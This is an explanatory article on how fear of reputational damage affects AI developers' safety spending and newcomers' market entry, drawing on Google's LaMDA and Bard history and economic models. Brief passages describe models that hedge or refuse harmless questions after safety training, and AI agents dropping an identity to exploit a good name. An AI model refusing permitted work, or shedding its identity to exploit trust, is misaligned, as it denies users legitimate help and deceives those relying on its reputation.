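# Reputational damage from AI safety failures and its effect on market entry and safety investment

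## Why would a safety failure cost an AI company business, and why might newcomers gain?

Reputational damage is the business a company loses because others trust it less. An artificial intelligence (AI) developer may suffer it after a safety failure, in which an AI system harms someone or breaks a safety standard that the public or regulators expect it to meet. The prospect of such damage may lead developers to spend more on safety. It may also matter more to large, established developers than to small new ones, and so affect who can compete with whom. Google's conduct in the winter of 2022–23 illustrates both possibilities.

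### Google and LaMDA

In December 2022 Google had a chatbot comparable to ChatGPT, called LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), but was keeping it from general release. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reports that Google already used some of the technology in its search engine, for instance to spot when a user might need personal help. Since August it had also let people try LaMDA in an app, but only in a few structured scenarios. Then OpenAI, a far smaller company, released ChatGPT to everyone and gained more than a million users in five days.

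At a staff meeting that month, an employee asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI division, replied that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Bienasz's *'It's Super Important We Get This Right'*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said Google needed to be "bold and responsible". They reasoned that a mistake would hurt Google more than it would hurt a startup. Billions of people use Google's search engine and have to trust its answers. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* points out that if LaMDA had started producing hateful or invented material, users might have lost confidence in their search results too. OpenAI had no search engine whose reputation could suffer, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, could say openly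 on Twitter that it was a mistake to rely on ChatGPT for anything important.

Google became less cautious that same December, when senior leaders declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive a product's flaws if Google called it an "experiment", according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (Olson, 2023) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value in a day, while shares in Microsoft,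 OpenAI's main backer, rose 3%.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that shortly before Bard opened to the public in March, Google's AI governance lead, Jen Gennai, overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard was not ready and could cause harm. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the team's list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority.

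It is hard to say how much of Google's original delay in releasing a chatbot came from fear for its reputation. Executives gave that reason at the time and have stood by it since, though they have some reason to prefer being seen as careful rather than slow. In 2025 Pichai said the chatbot had not reached a level where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. Google's co-founder Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* that the company was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". But he also said Google had not taken its own research seriously enough and had spent too little on computing power after publishing the transformer, the design on which today's language models rest. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, citing the Wall Street Journal,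 reports that executives also worried a chatbot would hurt a search advertising business worth over $200 billion. That worry would have held Google back even if LaMDA had never said anything offensive.

The $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value reflected a disappointing launch event and investors' fears that Google would lose ground to Microsoft, as well as the telescope mistake, according to The EastAfrican's *Alphabet shares dive after Google’s chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023). The mistake hurt nobody and is better described as poor quality than as a safety failure. Google's staff had found worse answers when testing Bard, including advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash. Giving such advice to the public would be a safety failure.

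### Reputational damage and legal costs

Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. A court may order the developer to pay compensation, a regulator may fine it, and its engineers will have to find and fix the fault. These legal and repair costs can be added up from judgments and invoices. Reputational damage is the business the developer loses when, for example, another hospital reads about the case and signs with a different supplier. That loss doesn't appear on any invoice, and the developer may never learn that the hospital was considering its product.

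In Britain, a firm's reputational loss can be separated from its penalty because financial regulators announce a case only once and state the full penalty at the same time. Any fall in the firm's market value beyond the penalty roughly reflects the business that investors expect it to lose. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), these reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. At that ratio, a firm fined £10 million loses about £90 million more in market value because people trust it less.

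The same research found such losses when a firm had harmed its customers or investors, but not when it had harmed third parties, presumably because third parties have no business to withdraw. If the pattern carries over to AI, a developer would lose business when its chatbot misleads a subscriber, but perhaps very little when a criminal uses the chatbot to defraud someone who isn't a customer. This is a reason to expect such a gap, but not proof of it, because banks and AI developers differ in many ways.

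When a safety failure damages an AI company's reputation, users can leave for another product, and investors can sell their shares or ask for better terms before they put in more money. Business customers have their own reputations to protect, and many are nervous about AI. According to *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (Vien, 2025), 72% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in their 2025 annual filings, up from 12% in 2023, and reputational threats worried them most. But naming a risk in a filing takes little effort and is weak evidence that a company would drop a supplier.

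Staff can also leave, sometimes for a rival. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, the two heads of its ethical AI team, in a dispute that became public in 2020 and 2021. Samy Bengio, who had overseen their work, and several other researchers later joined competitors.

Regulators can cause both legal costs and reputational damage. A fine is a legal cost, but when a regulator trusts a company less and therefore inspects its next product more closely, the resulting delay and lost sales are reputational damage.

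*Hacking Corporate Reputations* (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company can have a good reputation with one of these groups and a bad one with another. It follows companies after data breaches and about 2,700 other damaging events, such as bad news about a firm's social conduct. In the published version (Akey, Lewellen and colleagues, 2026), share prices fell by 1–1.5% around both kinds of event. Companies then spent money on the people they had let down. They raised wages by up to $1,200 per worker, but only when the breach had exposed employees' records. Firms with large government contracts increased their political donations more than others did. Charitable giving rose by up to $1.85 million a year for four years. Companies spend this money to regain trust, in addition to losing whatever business the event has already cost them.

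Akey and colleagues chose to study data breaches because a breach reveals little about the quality of what a company sells. Their example is a theft of staff records at Coca-Cola, which does not affect how the drink tastes. AI safety failures are seldom so separate from the product. When a chatbot threatens a user, other users learn something about both the chatbot and the company. Some leave because they now know the product is worse than they thought, and others because they no longer trust the company. Both groups count as lost business here, but winning back the first requires repairing the chatbot, while winning back the second requires showing that the company can be trusted.

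### What keeps newcomers out

An incumbent is a developer already established in a market, with many users and much data. A newcomer is one trying to enter that market and win users from the incumbent. In December 2022, Google was an incumbent in search and OpenAI was the newcomer. The example fits only loosely, because the chatbot market was barely established and OpenAI had Microsoft's money behind it. The roles can also change. By 2024 ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and OpenAI had become an incumbent.

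A barrier to entry is anything that makes it hard for a newcomer to compete with existing firms. In AI, the usual worry is about data and computing power. Training a large model is expensive up front, but answering each additional question costs little, so a company with many customers can spread the training cost across them. Those customers also supply data for the next model. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) set out this argument in *Safety vs. Performance* and then question it.

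Training data are the examples a model learns from, such as books, web pages, computer code, and conversations that people have rated or corrected. Developers collect some, buy some, and get more from their own users, but a newcomer has few users.

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its training data grow. Typically, each doubling of the data reduces the error by less than the previous doubling did. An incumbent with far more data should therefore stay ahead, but by less than the difference in data might suggest.

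The incumbent's position would look very strong if only performance mattered, but incumbents also have to worry about safety, which can reduce performance. The alignment tax is the usefulness a model loses when its developer trains it to be safer. For example, a model trained to avoid dangerous answers may also hedge or refuse when a question is harmless, giving the user a worse answer than a less cautious model would.

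Jagadeesan and colleagues argue that incumbents have to give up more usefulness for safety than newcomers do. The public and regulators watch an incumbent's model for threatening behaviour, dangerous information and jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A newcomer has fewer users and so may attract less attention. Legal requirements also often apply mainly to models trained with the most resources. The newcomer can therefore put more effort into making its model useful, and in their mathematical model of this competition, it can catch up with much less data than the incumbent has.

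### Two effects of the same fear

Fear of reputational damage may therefore lead an incumbent to invest in safety, which means spending money, data or effort on making failures rarer or less harmful. For example, it might test a model before release or pay people to write examples of safe answers. In 2021, after the dispute over Gebru and Mitchell had hurt its public image, Google pledged to double the size of its AI ethics team. Two years later, current and former workers told Bloomberg that the group had lost its influence and that managers had told safety staff not to get in the way of new products. If they are right, concern for its reputation led Google to make a commitment but did not protect that commitment once a competitor had pulled ahead.

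An incumbent's restraint may also leave room for a newcomer with less reputation to lose. The incumbent may release a safer but less helpful product, the case Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse, or release nothing, as Google did with LaMDA. Releasing nothing leaves more room because the newcomer has no rival product to beat, and it doesn't improve safety once people are using the newcomer's product instead.

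A newcomer's arrival can also change how much the incumbent has to fear. At the time, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted that ChatGPT would absorb criticism otherwise aimed at Google and teach people to be sceptical of chatbots, so that Google could then release its own to a more forgiving public. Pichai remembers it similarly, as a moment when "the window had shifted". On this view, an incumbent's caution depends partly on what others have already got away with, and it can weaken even if the technology hasn't improved.

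It is less certain that newcomers have less to lose. They usually have less money at stake, but Alphabet's $100 billion loss was only about 8% of its market value, and Google still had its search engine. A startup with a single product might lose far less money in a serious failure and still not survive it. Newcomers may be shielded because fewer people are watching them and those people expect less. That protection shrinks as their user numbers grow.

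## When does the fear of lost business make a developer pay for safety?

A developer that fears losing customers has a reason to spend on safety, but only up to a limit that depends on the developer and the kind of harm. Economists worked out most of the reasoning around 1980 for ordinary goods whose quality buyers can't judge until they have paid.

### The repeat-purchase theory

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) ask what makes a firm keep its promises when no court will enforce them. They assume that managers care only about money and that customers tell each other everything, so if a firm sells one customer something worse than it promised, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it.

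The fear of losing customers isn't enough by itself to keep firms honest. Suppose competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave, and it does better to cheat them once and close. Firms keep their promises only if the price stays far enough above cost that their future profits are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra amount customers pay to "protection money".

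Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large this extra payment, or premium, has to be. Say a carefully made product costs $100 to produce and a careless one, which looks the same to the buyer, costs $80. The interest rate from one purchase to the next is 10%. At a price of $102, a firm that switches to careless production makes $22 once and then loses its customers. A firm that stays careful makes $2 now and $2 in every later period, which at 10% interest is also worth $22 today. So $102 is the lowest price at which honesty pays. In general

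p = c + r(c − c₀)

where p is the price, c the cost of the careful product, c₀ the cost of the careless one and r the interest rate.

The premium has to be larger if buyers may not notice carelessness. The working-paper version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), shows that r must then be divided by the chance that buyers notice in any one period. The premium rises from $2 to $4 if they notice half the time, and to $20 if they notice one time in ten. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of something buyers may fail to judge even after using a product.

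A newcomer in this market has no reputation, so buyers will pay it only $80, the price of a carelessly made product. If its product costs $100 to make, it loses $20 at first, which it then earns back through the $2 premium. For OpenAI in 2022, having no reputation looked more like a freedom than an expense. ChatGPT was free to try, so its first users risked little money on an unknown supplier. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would be closer to the buyers in Shapiro's model. Shapiro doesn't regard the $20 loss as a barrier to entry, since every established firm once took the same loss, but suggests that being first could be an advantage in other economic models.

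### What a precaution is worth

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm chooses whether to cheat, and everyone finds out if it does. An AI safety failure is partly a matter of chance, and the public may not notice it or know which company to blame. To cover this case, the theory has to include the probability of a failure and the probability that the public notices it and blames the right company.

Let p₀ be the probability of a failure without some precaution and p₁ the probability with it. Let d be the chance that people notice a failure and trace it to the developer, L the future business the developer would then lose, and C the cost of the precaution. Without the precaution, the developer expects to lose p₀ × d × L. With it, the developer expects to lose p₁ × d × L and also pays C. The precaution pays for itself if

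(p₀ − p₁) × d × L > C

L has to be measured in profit. If a customer pays $10 million a year and costs $9 million to serve, the developer loses only $1 million a year when that customer leaves.

An incumbent might make $50 million a year from customers who would leave after a failure. At 10% interest, those profits are worth $500 million today. Suppose a precaution would cut the risk of failure from 5% to 3%, and half of failures are noticed and traced to the developer. The precaution is then worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 million, or $5 million, to the incumbent. For a newcomer making $2 million a year, with $20 million at stake, the same precaution is worth $200,000. If it costs $1 million, only the incumbent buys it.

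The newcomer's users are not necessarily worse protected in every respect. If the newcomer has 1/25 as many users as the incumbent, it is willing to spend as much per user. The difference in total spending matters most for precautions that cost about the same however many people use the product, such as thoroughly testing a model before release.

Klein and Leffler also assume that customers never come back. If customers returned after two years, the incumbent would lose about $87 million instead of $500 million, and the precaution would be worth less than $0.9 million. Shapiro (1982) points out in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that a reputation rewards a seller for good quality only after a delay. The delay weakens the incentive, so reputation can work only imperfectly.

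The developer can also reduce its expected loss by making failures harder to notice. With a 5% risk of failure, lowering d from 50% to 30% saves the incumbent $5 million, as much as the precaution does. Customers may punish a cover-up more than the failure itself, but a company that cares only about its reputation still has a reason to compare hiding failures with taking the precaution.

Klein and Leffler argue that a firm's promises are more believable when it has spent money it can't recover if its customers leave, such as the cost of advertising its name. That money works like a deposit that the firm forfeits by cheating. Equipment the firm could easily sell doesn't serve this purpose. By this reasoning, a developer's computer chips are a weak guarantee of its good behaviour, since other companies would gladly rent them. The money it spent training a model is a better guarantee, at least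 if nobody else would want to buy that model after a scandal.

### Harm to people who aren't customers

The condition counts only business the developer would lose. L is therefore close to zero when a failure harms people who aren't the developer's customers, as the British research on financial penalties suggests, unless customers are upset on the victims' behalf.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as a market failure. Its example is an AI system that people use to make sexual images of someone without that person's consent. The harm to the victim is not counted in the cost of developing the product. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of accidents. Market forces give a firm more incentive to be careful when its product might injure a buyer, but too little incentive to prevent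 catastrophes that mainly harm others. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could fill part of this gap.

Some customers affect a firm's safety choices more than others. Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, study a firm with market power whose customers can see exactly how safe its product is. The firm chooses the level of safety that suits the marginal customer, who is only just willing to buy. Suppose a chatbot has equal numbers of light and heavy users, and a precaution costing $3 per user would spare each light user $1 of expected harm and each heavy user $10. The precaution would be worth having, because it would spare the average user $5.50 of expected harm. But if the light users are about to leave and the developer charges everyone the same price, it can raise that price by only $1 without losing them, so it leaves the precaution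 out.

In Hua and Spier's analysis, a firm spends too little on safety when people who use its product more also get more out of it, even after allowing for their extra accidents. The firm also refuses to promise compensation in its contracts, because the money would go mainly to heavy users, who would have paid more anyway. If the people most at risk are instead the ones about to leave, the firm spends too much on safety unless it offers compensation. Which case fits chatbots is an empirical question, but the most intensive users are plausibly both the most attached to the product and the most exposed to its risks.

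### Failures that are hard to trace

If only one failure in twenty is noticed and traced, the incumbent's precaution is worth $0.5 million instead of $5 million. AI failures are likely to be hard to notice or trace, for several reasons. A biased hiring model might turn away thousands of applicants without any of them learning why. Bengio and colleagues note that even obvious harm can be hard to connect to a particular design choice. They also note that responsibility is spread over the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, the organisation that deployed it and the user.

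A downstream firm is a business whose product runs on another company's model, and the company that supplies the model is its provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) assumes that providers suffer no direct reputational loss, because they don't fully control what downstream firms do with their models. This is a simplification, since people can easily identify the company when Google's own chatbot makes a mistake. The assumption fits better when a bank's chatbot misleads a customer who doesn't know which company trained the model.

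Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, they trust the whole industry less. The careless firm then bears only part of any resulting loss of business, and its rivals bear the rest.

### Losses larger than the firm

A company can't lose more than it is worth. If a failure would do $10 billion of harm, a precaution that cuts its probability by 2 percentage points is worth $200 million to society. A developer worth $500 million would pay at most $10 million for that precaution, even if it were certain to get the blame, and one worth $20 million would pay at most $400,000.

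Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof if its assets can't cover the damages a court might award against it. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed that firms disregard any liability beyond their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to AI legal services and finds the problem especially acute there because many providers are young companies with little money.

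A developer can lose no more than it is worth, whether through legal costs, reputational damage or both. If compensation alone would bankrupt it, the threat of also losing customers gives it no further reason to invest in safety. If $1 billion in harm would ruin it, it also gains nothing from a precaution that would reduce the harm from $10 billion to $1 billion. Fear of lost business therefore does least to prevent the largest disasters, for big developers as well as small ones.

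### Companies that live on future growth

The newcomer with $20 million at stake was making a steady $2 million a year. Many startups are worth far more than their current profits would justify because investors expect them to grow. If the newcomer's profits instead grew by 8% a year indefinitely, they would be worth $100 million today and the precaution would be worth $1 million, five times as much as before. Klein and Leffler reach the same conclusion about growing firms in general, which need a smaller premium to stay honest because they have more future business to protect.

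A startup with few sales but a high valuation may therefore have almost as much to lose as an incumbent, if its managers believe the valuation. But startups often fail for reasons unrelated to safety. If the newcomer's profits were steady and it had a 30% chance of closing each year for such reasons, its future business would be worth only $3.5 million, and the precaution would be worth only $35,000. In Klein and Leffler's extreme case, everyone knows when a firm will close. The firm has no reason to be honest in its last period, so customers won't trust it then, which removes its reason to be honest in the period before, and so on back to the start. If the closing date is uncertain, concern for its reputation can still keep the firm honest.

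Delays also cost a company more when it is growing. Trout describes AI developers as being in a race for market share that they may not survive. For a growing company, a precaution that delays a launch by three months costs much more than the salaries of the people who implement the precaution.

A failed company might also start again under another name, which Klein and Leffler assume cannot happen. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines markets in which AI agents, programs that act and trade on their own, can drop an identity and rebuild a reputation under a new one. If this is easy enough, an agent may gain more from exploiting its good name once than from keeping it. Changing identity is an option for the operator of an obscure app, but hardly for a well-known developer.

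### When users learn about safety from the media

Klein and Leffler assume that customers tell each other everything, but few AI users can judge a model's safety themselves, and many rely on the news. In May 2024 Google's search engine began answering some questions with AI, and it advised one person whose cheese kept sliding off a pizza to add glue to the sauce. The answer went viral, newspapers reported it, and Google adjusted the feature. The same month Vox revealed that clauses in OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, which had made problems harder to notice. OpenAI then removed the clauses.

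In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) used a mathematical model to find out when coverage like this can keep developers building safe products without government help. Each developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs more to make. Users can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow a news outlet. A reliable outlet investigates and charges for it, while an unreliable one is free but no more accurate than a coin toss.

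In one of their simulations, a developer gains 0.4 whenever someone adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The reliable outlet costs 0.05 and is right 90% of the time. The average payoffs are then:

| What the user does | Safe product: user | Safe product: developer | Unsafe product: user | Unsafe product: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
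| Adopts nothing | 0 | −0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Adopts everything | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.80 | 0.40 |
| Follows the unreliable outlet | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| Follows the reliable outlet | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.13 | 0.04 |

Only people who follow the reliable outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently. A safe developer wins 90% of them and an unsafe one 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points. If safety costs 0.1, it therefore pays when 0.8 × 0.4 × the share of users who follow the outlet is greater than 0.1, which requires a share of more than about 31%. If safety costs 0.2, the share has to be more than about 63%. This is the repeat-purchase condition again, where the chance that users notice an unsafe product now depends on the outlet's readership and accuracy. Even if every user followed the outlet, it would also have to be right more than 62.5% of the time when safety costs 0.1, and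 more than 75% of the time when safety costs 0.2.

The model then lets people change their behaviour. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, as if people were copying whoever was doing well. At the payoffs in the table, a user gains by following the reliable outlet only while between 30% and 88% of developers are safe. Below that range, users do better to avoid AI altogether, and above it they do better to trust every developer and save the subscription fee.

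The result is often a cycle. When users follow the outlet, developers make their products safe. Users then see little point in paying for safety news and adopt every product, which makes carelessness profitable again. Unsafe products spread until users return to the outlet. Safe development keeps coming back but never lasts, and unsafe products harm some users in every cycle.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues varied the costs while keeping the reliable outlet right 90% of the time. Safe development survived as long as information cost users less than about 0.35 and safety cost developers less than about 0.25, and it collapsed above either limit. The limit on safety costs is roughly 60% of the 0.4 a developer gains from each adoption. The higher the costs, the more accurate the outlet had to be. News rarely costs a reader nearly as much as a useful product is worth, so in practice the price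 of information seems less of an obstacle than its accuracy and the number of people who follow it.

The outcome also depends on the starting point. With safety costing 0.2 and information 0.05, the cycle continued when half of developers were safe at the start. When 45% were, users gave up on AI and every developer became unsafe. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to this collapse. However, in simulations with 100 users and 50 developers who occasionally tried a new strategy at random, populations recovered even when they began with no safe developers and no users willing to adopt AI.

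The model covers only harm to users, so it can't show whether newspapers would make developers care about harm to anyone else. It also assumes that each user has a single source of news and that outlets make random mistakes rather than being consistently hostile or friendly to AI companies.

### Who pays for the investigation?

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues assume that one outlet investigates. In a related model, many of the same researchers instead let commentators, such as journalists, decide whether investigating is worthwhile, and they add a regulator (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025, *Media and responsible AI governance*). Commentators gain reputation when they are right and lose it when they are wrong. Those who don't investigate guess, and in the simulations they are right half the time.

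If all users follow the commentators, a commentator gains by investigating when the cost is less than half the sum of the reward for being right and the penalty for being wrong. Balabanova and colleagues tried costs of 0.5 and 5, and describe 5 as the less realistic. With a penalty of 1, any reward justifies the lower cost, but the higher cost requires a reward above 9, while a user gains only 4 from a safe product. At the higher cost, honest reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased when the rewards and penalties for commentators were low. Higher rewards and penalties restored both honest reporting and safety.

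It also matters whom the commentators investigate. When they investigate developers, nobody adopts a product they expose as unsafe. The developer chooses safety because a safe product earns 3.5 (4 from adoption, less 0.5 for safety) and an exposed unsafe one earns nothing. Regulators see that they aren't needed and stop checking. When commentators investigate regulators instead, developers stay safe only if the fine for being unsafe is larger than the cost of safety and the regulator gains more from users' trust than it spends on enforcement. If regulation costs 5 and brings a benefit of 4, the second condition fails and developers don't stay safe.

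These results depend on the assumption that even an unsafe product gives users a fifth of the benefit of a safe one, so users never lose by adopting it. If unsafe products do users more harm than good, there is a second stable outcome in which nobody uses AI, builds it safely or investigates it.

Balabanova and colleagues also had four copies of either GPT-4o or Mistral Large play a single round of the game as commentator, user, developer and regulator. The models couldn't communicate, and each received the payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices, with the choices labelled only "Option A" and "Option B". Commentators investigated whenever the reward for being right was high enough. With no reward, a larger penalty for mistakes made them more willing to investigate. Developers mostly chose safety when commentators were investigating them, and did so less often when commentators were investigating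 regulators. Regulators almost never enforced the rules, although the mathematical model predicted more enforcement when commentators investigated them.

The runs are weak evidence about people. A player that has just read a payoff table can choose the larger number without caring about its reputation, and in a single round it has no future business to lose. A real editor deciding whether to spend six months investigating an AI company has no such table and doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

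## How much data does a newcomer need if only the incumbent must be safe?

An earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes a lack of data as a high barrier for newcomers. This barrier should be highest when the incumbent has unlimited data, which is the case Jagadeesan and colleagues examine. Their incumbent has to keep its model reasonably safe, while their newcomer has limited data and can ignore safety altogether. They calculate how much data the newcomer needs to make its model as useful as the incumbent's.

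### Two answers to every question

In the model, each question has a most useful answer and a safest answer, both represented as numbers. For example, if someone asks a chatbot about combining two medicines, the answer could be scored from 0 to 10 by how much detail it gives. The most useful answer would be a 10, with full doses and timings, and the safest would be a 0, which only tells the person to ask a pharmacist.

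Each company starts with a set of unlabelled questions. It labels a share of them, α, with the most useful answer and the rest with the safest answer. If α is 0.8, the model trains on the most useful answer for 80% of the questions and the safest answer for the other 20%. Jagadeesan and colleagues represent the choice this way because deciding on the mix of data is a central part of training a language model. Labelling is also expensive, so a company may have to divide a limited budget between usefulness and safety.

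The company then fits a model to its examples. Linear regression predicts an answer as a weighted sum of a question's features, using the weights that minimize the average squared error on the training examples. The companies here use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights so that the model doesn't fit the quirks of a small dataset too closely. Each company chooses the size of its penalty.

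Regression with a very large number of features predicts with a weighted sum, so it is far simpler than a language model and can be analysed mathematically. But its error falls with more data along the same kind of curve that researchers have measured in language models. Jagadeesan and colleagues let the number of features grow without limit for both companies, so computing power plays no part and the newcomer's only handicap is a shortage of data.

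A model's performance loss is the average squared distance between its answers and the most useful ones, and its safety violation is the same measure taken against the safest answers. A company suffers reputational damage if its model's safety violation exceeds the company's safety constraint, τ. Jagadeesan and colleagues give the incumbent a lower τ because they assume that the public and regulators are stricter with it, an assumption that evidence could contradict.

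Each company makes its AI model as useful as its constraint allows, so no company in this theory ever suffers reputational damage. The constraint is absolute, as if any damage would be fatal to the company, whereas in the repeat-purchase theory a developer may decide that the risk is worth taking.

The constraint also applies to an average over all questions. Google's advice to put glue on pizza was one answer among many, so it would hardly have changed such an average. In *Safety versus performance*, the journal version of the work, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2025) say that safety on worst-case questions doesn't fit their regression, though they expect stricter scrutiny of incumbents to help newcomers there too.

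In slides presenting their market model, Jagadeesan and colleagues say users pick the AI model with the lowest performance loss among those that have escaped scrutiny. Because users in the market model all ask the same mix of questions, they all choose the newcomer if its loss is 0.039 and the incumbent's is 0.040. The market-entry threshold is the least data the newcomer needs to match the incumbent's performance while meeting its own safety constraint.

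### What safety costs the incumbent

An incumbent with unlimited data and α = 0.8 has seen the question about medicines labeled 10 four times as often as 0. Regression gives an answer of 8, with an average squared error of 0.8 × 2² + 0.2 × 8², or 16. An answer of 7 or 9 would raise the error to 17. More data can't move the answer closer to 10, because the incumbent's labels average 8.

The answer of 8 is 2 away from the most useful answer and 8 away from the safest, so this question contributes 4 to the performance loss and 64 to the safety violation. The two target answers are 10 apart, or 100 when squared. Let L be the average of this squared distance over all questions. (It is unrelated to the lost business that L stood for in the condition for buying a precaution.) With unlimited data, the model's answer to every question lies the same fraction of the way between the two targets, so that

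performance loss = (1 − α)²L

safety violation = α²L

The incumbent wants α to be as large as possible, but α²L must not exceed τ. The largest share it can label for usefulness is therefore √(τ/L). Putting that into the first formula gives its performance loss:

(1 − √(τ/L))²L = (√L − √τ)²

If L is 100 and the public tolerates a violation of 64, the incumbent's loss is (10 − 8)², or 4, as in the example.

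The formula holds when τ is between a quarter of L and L itself. If τ is below a quarter of L, the incumbent would have to label more than half its data with safe answers. Jagadeesan and colleagues exclude that case so that safety doesn't dominate the company's decision. If τ is above L, the constraint has no effect, because even a model trained only for usefulness would satisfy it.

Because the safety violation and the performance loss depend on squares, the first steps towards safety add little performance loss. If L is 1, an incumbent that switches the first tenth of its labels from useful answers to safe ones reduces its safety violation from 1 to 0.81 and raises its performance loss from 0 to only 0.01. Switching the second tenth reduces the violation to 0.64 but raises the loss to 0.04, so it improves safety slightly less and adds three times as much loss. The incumbent can't remove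 even a loss of 0.01 by collecting more data, whereas the newcomer can reduce its own loss below any positive level if it collects enough.

### What the newcomer needs to match it

The newcomer has no safety constraint, so it labels all its data with the most useful answers. (Jagadeesan and colleagues check that mixing in some safe answers wouldn't help it.) It is aiming at the right target and misses only because it has too few examples. Its performance loss follows a scaling law, falling in proportion to

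N^(−ν)

where N is the number of examples and ν, the exponent, gives the speed. Jagadeesan and colleagues use ν = 0.34 when they apply their results to language models. At that speed, halving the loss takes about 7.7 times as much data.

The newcomer catches up when its loss equals the incumbent's. Leaving out constants, this happens when N^(−ν) = (√L − √τ)², which gives the market-entry threshold:

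N = (√L − √τ)^(−2/ν)

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. The short proof in the main text gives the incumbent's loss as √L − √τ, but the full proof in the appendix has the square of this difference. Without the square, the exponent in the theorem would be −1/ν instead of −2/ν.

With L = 1, ν = 0.34 and all constants set to 1, the threshold depends on the incumbent's safety constraint as follows:

| Incumbent's safety constraint τ | Share α it labels for usefulness | Its performance loss | Data the newcomer needs |
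|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 220 |
| 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 13,000 |
| 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 760,000 |
| 0.9025 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 45 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No finite amount is enough |

The numbers in the last column are not estimates of how much data any real company needs. The theorem gives the threshold only up to a constant. That constant depends on the statistical properties of the questions and answers, and nobody has measured it for a chatbot. Also, each data point in the theorem is a single question with a numerical answer, which has no obvious equivalent in the text that language models learn from.

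Only the ratios between the amounts of data needed at different thresholds are meaningful. When τ rises from 0.64 to 0.81, the incumbent's loss falls by three quarters, and the newcomer needs about 59 times as much data to match it. The same changes occur from each row to the next, except for the last row. Even the ratio of 59 assumes that the unknown constant is the same at both thresholds, but the theorem guarantees only that it stays within fixed limits.

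Relaxing the incumbent's constraint by about a quarter can thus raise the newcomer's data requirement from modest to prohibitive. Small errors in estimating τ matter just as much, and nobody knows how to measure τ for a real company. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that a newcomer can beat an incumbent with unlimited data than as a guide to how easily it can do so.

### How fast errors fall

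The ratio of 59 depends heavily on the exponent ν. If ν were 0.5, the newcomer would need only 16 times as much data. In the regression model, ν is higher when a few features account for most of the variation between questions, and when the right answers depend mainly on those features. A newcomer in such a market learns quickly and needs less data to enter.

Jagadeesan and colleagues take 0.34 from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Hoffmann's team described a model's error as the sum of three parts. The first is constant, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every next word. The second shrinks as the model gets larger, and the third shrinks as the model learns from more text.

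The 0.34 is the exponent Hoffmann's team estimated for model size. Their exponent for data, which is the relevant one for a newcomer short of data, was about 0.28. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce these estimates using 240 data points read off the colours in a published chart, and got 0.37 for data. They traced part of the discrepancy to software that had stopped searching for the best fit too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed.

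The ratio of 59 becomes about 130 with the original data exponent (0.285 before heavier rounding) and about 44 with the corrected one. The second figure is better because the corrected formula fits the data more closely. A small revision to the exponent can therefore change the answer threefold, though none of these changes alters the direction of the result.

The exponent also describes only the part of the error that data can remove. In the regression model, each question has one exact useful answer, so the newcomer's loss can fall to zero. In language models some error always remains, so a newcomer's total error falls more slowly than the exponent suggests. This matters less when comparing two companies, since both face the same unavoidable error.

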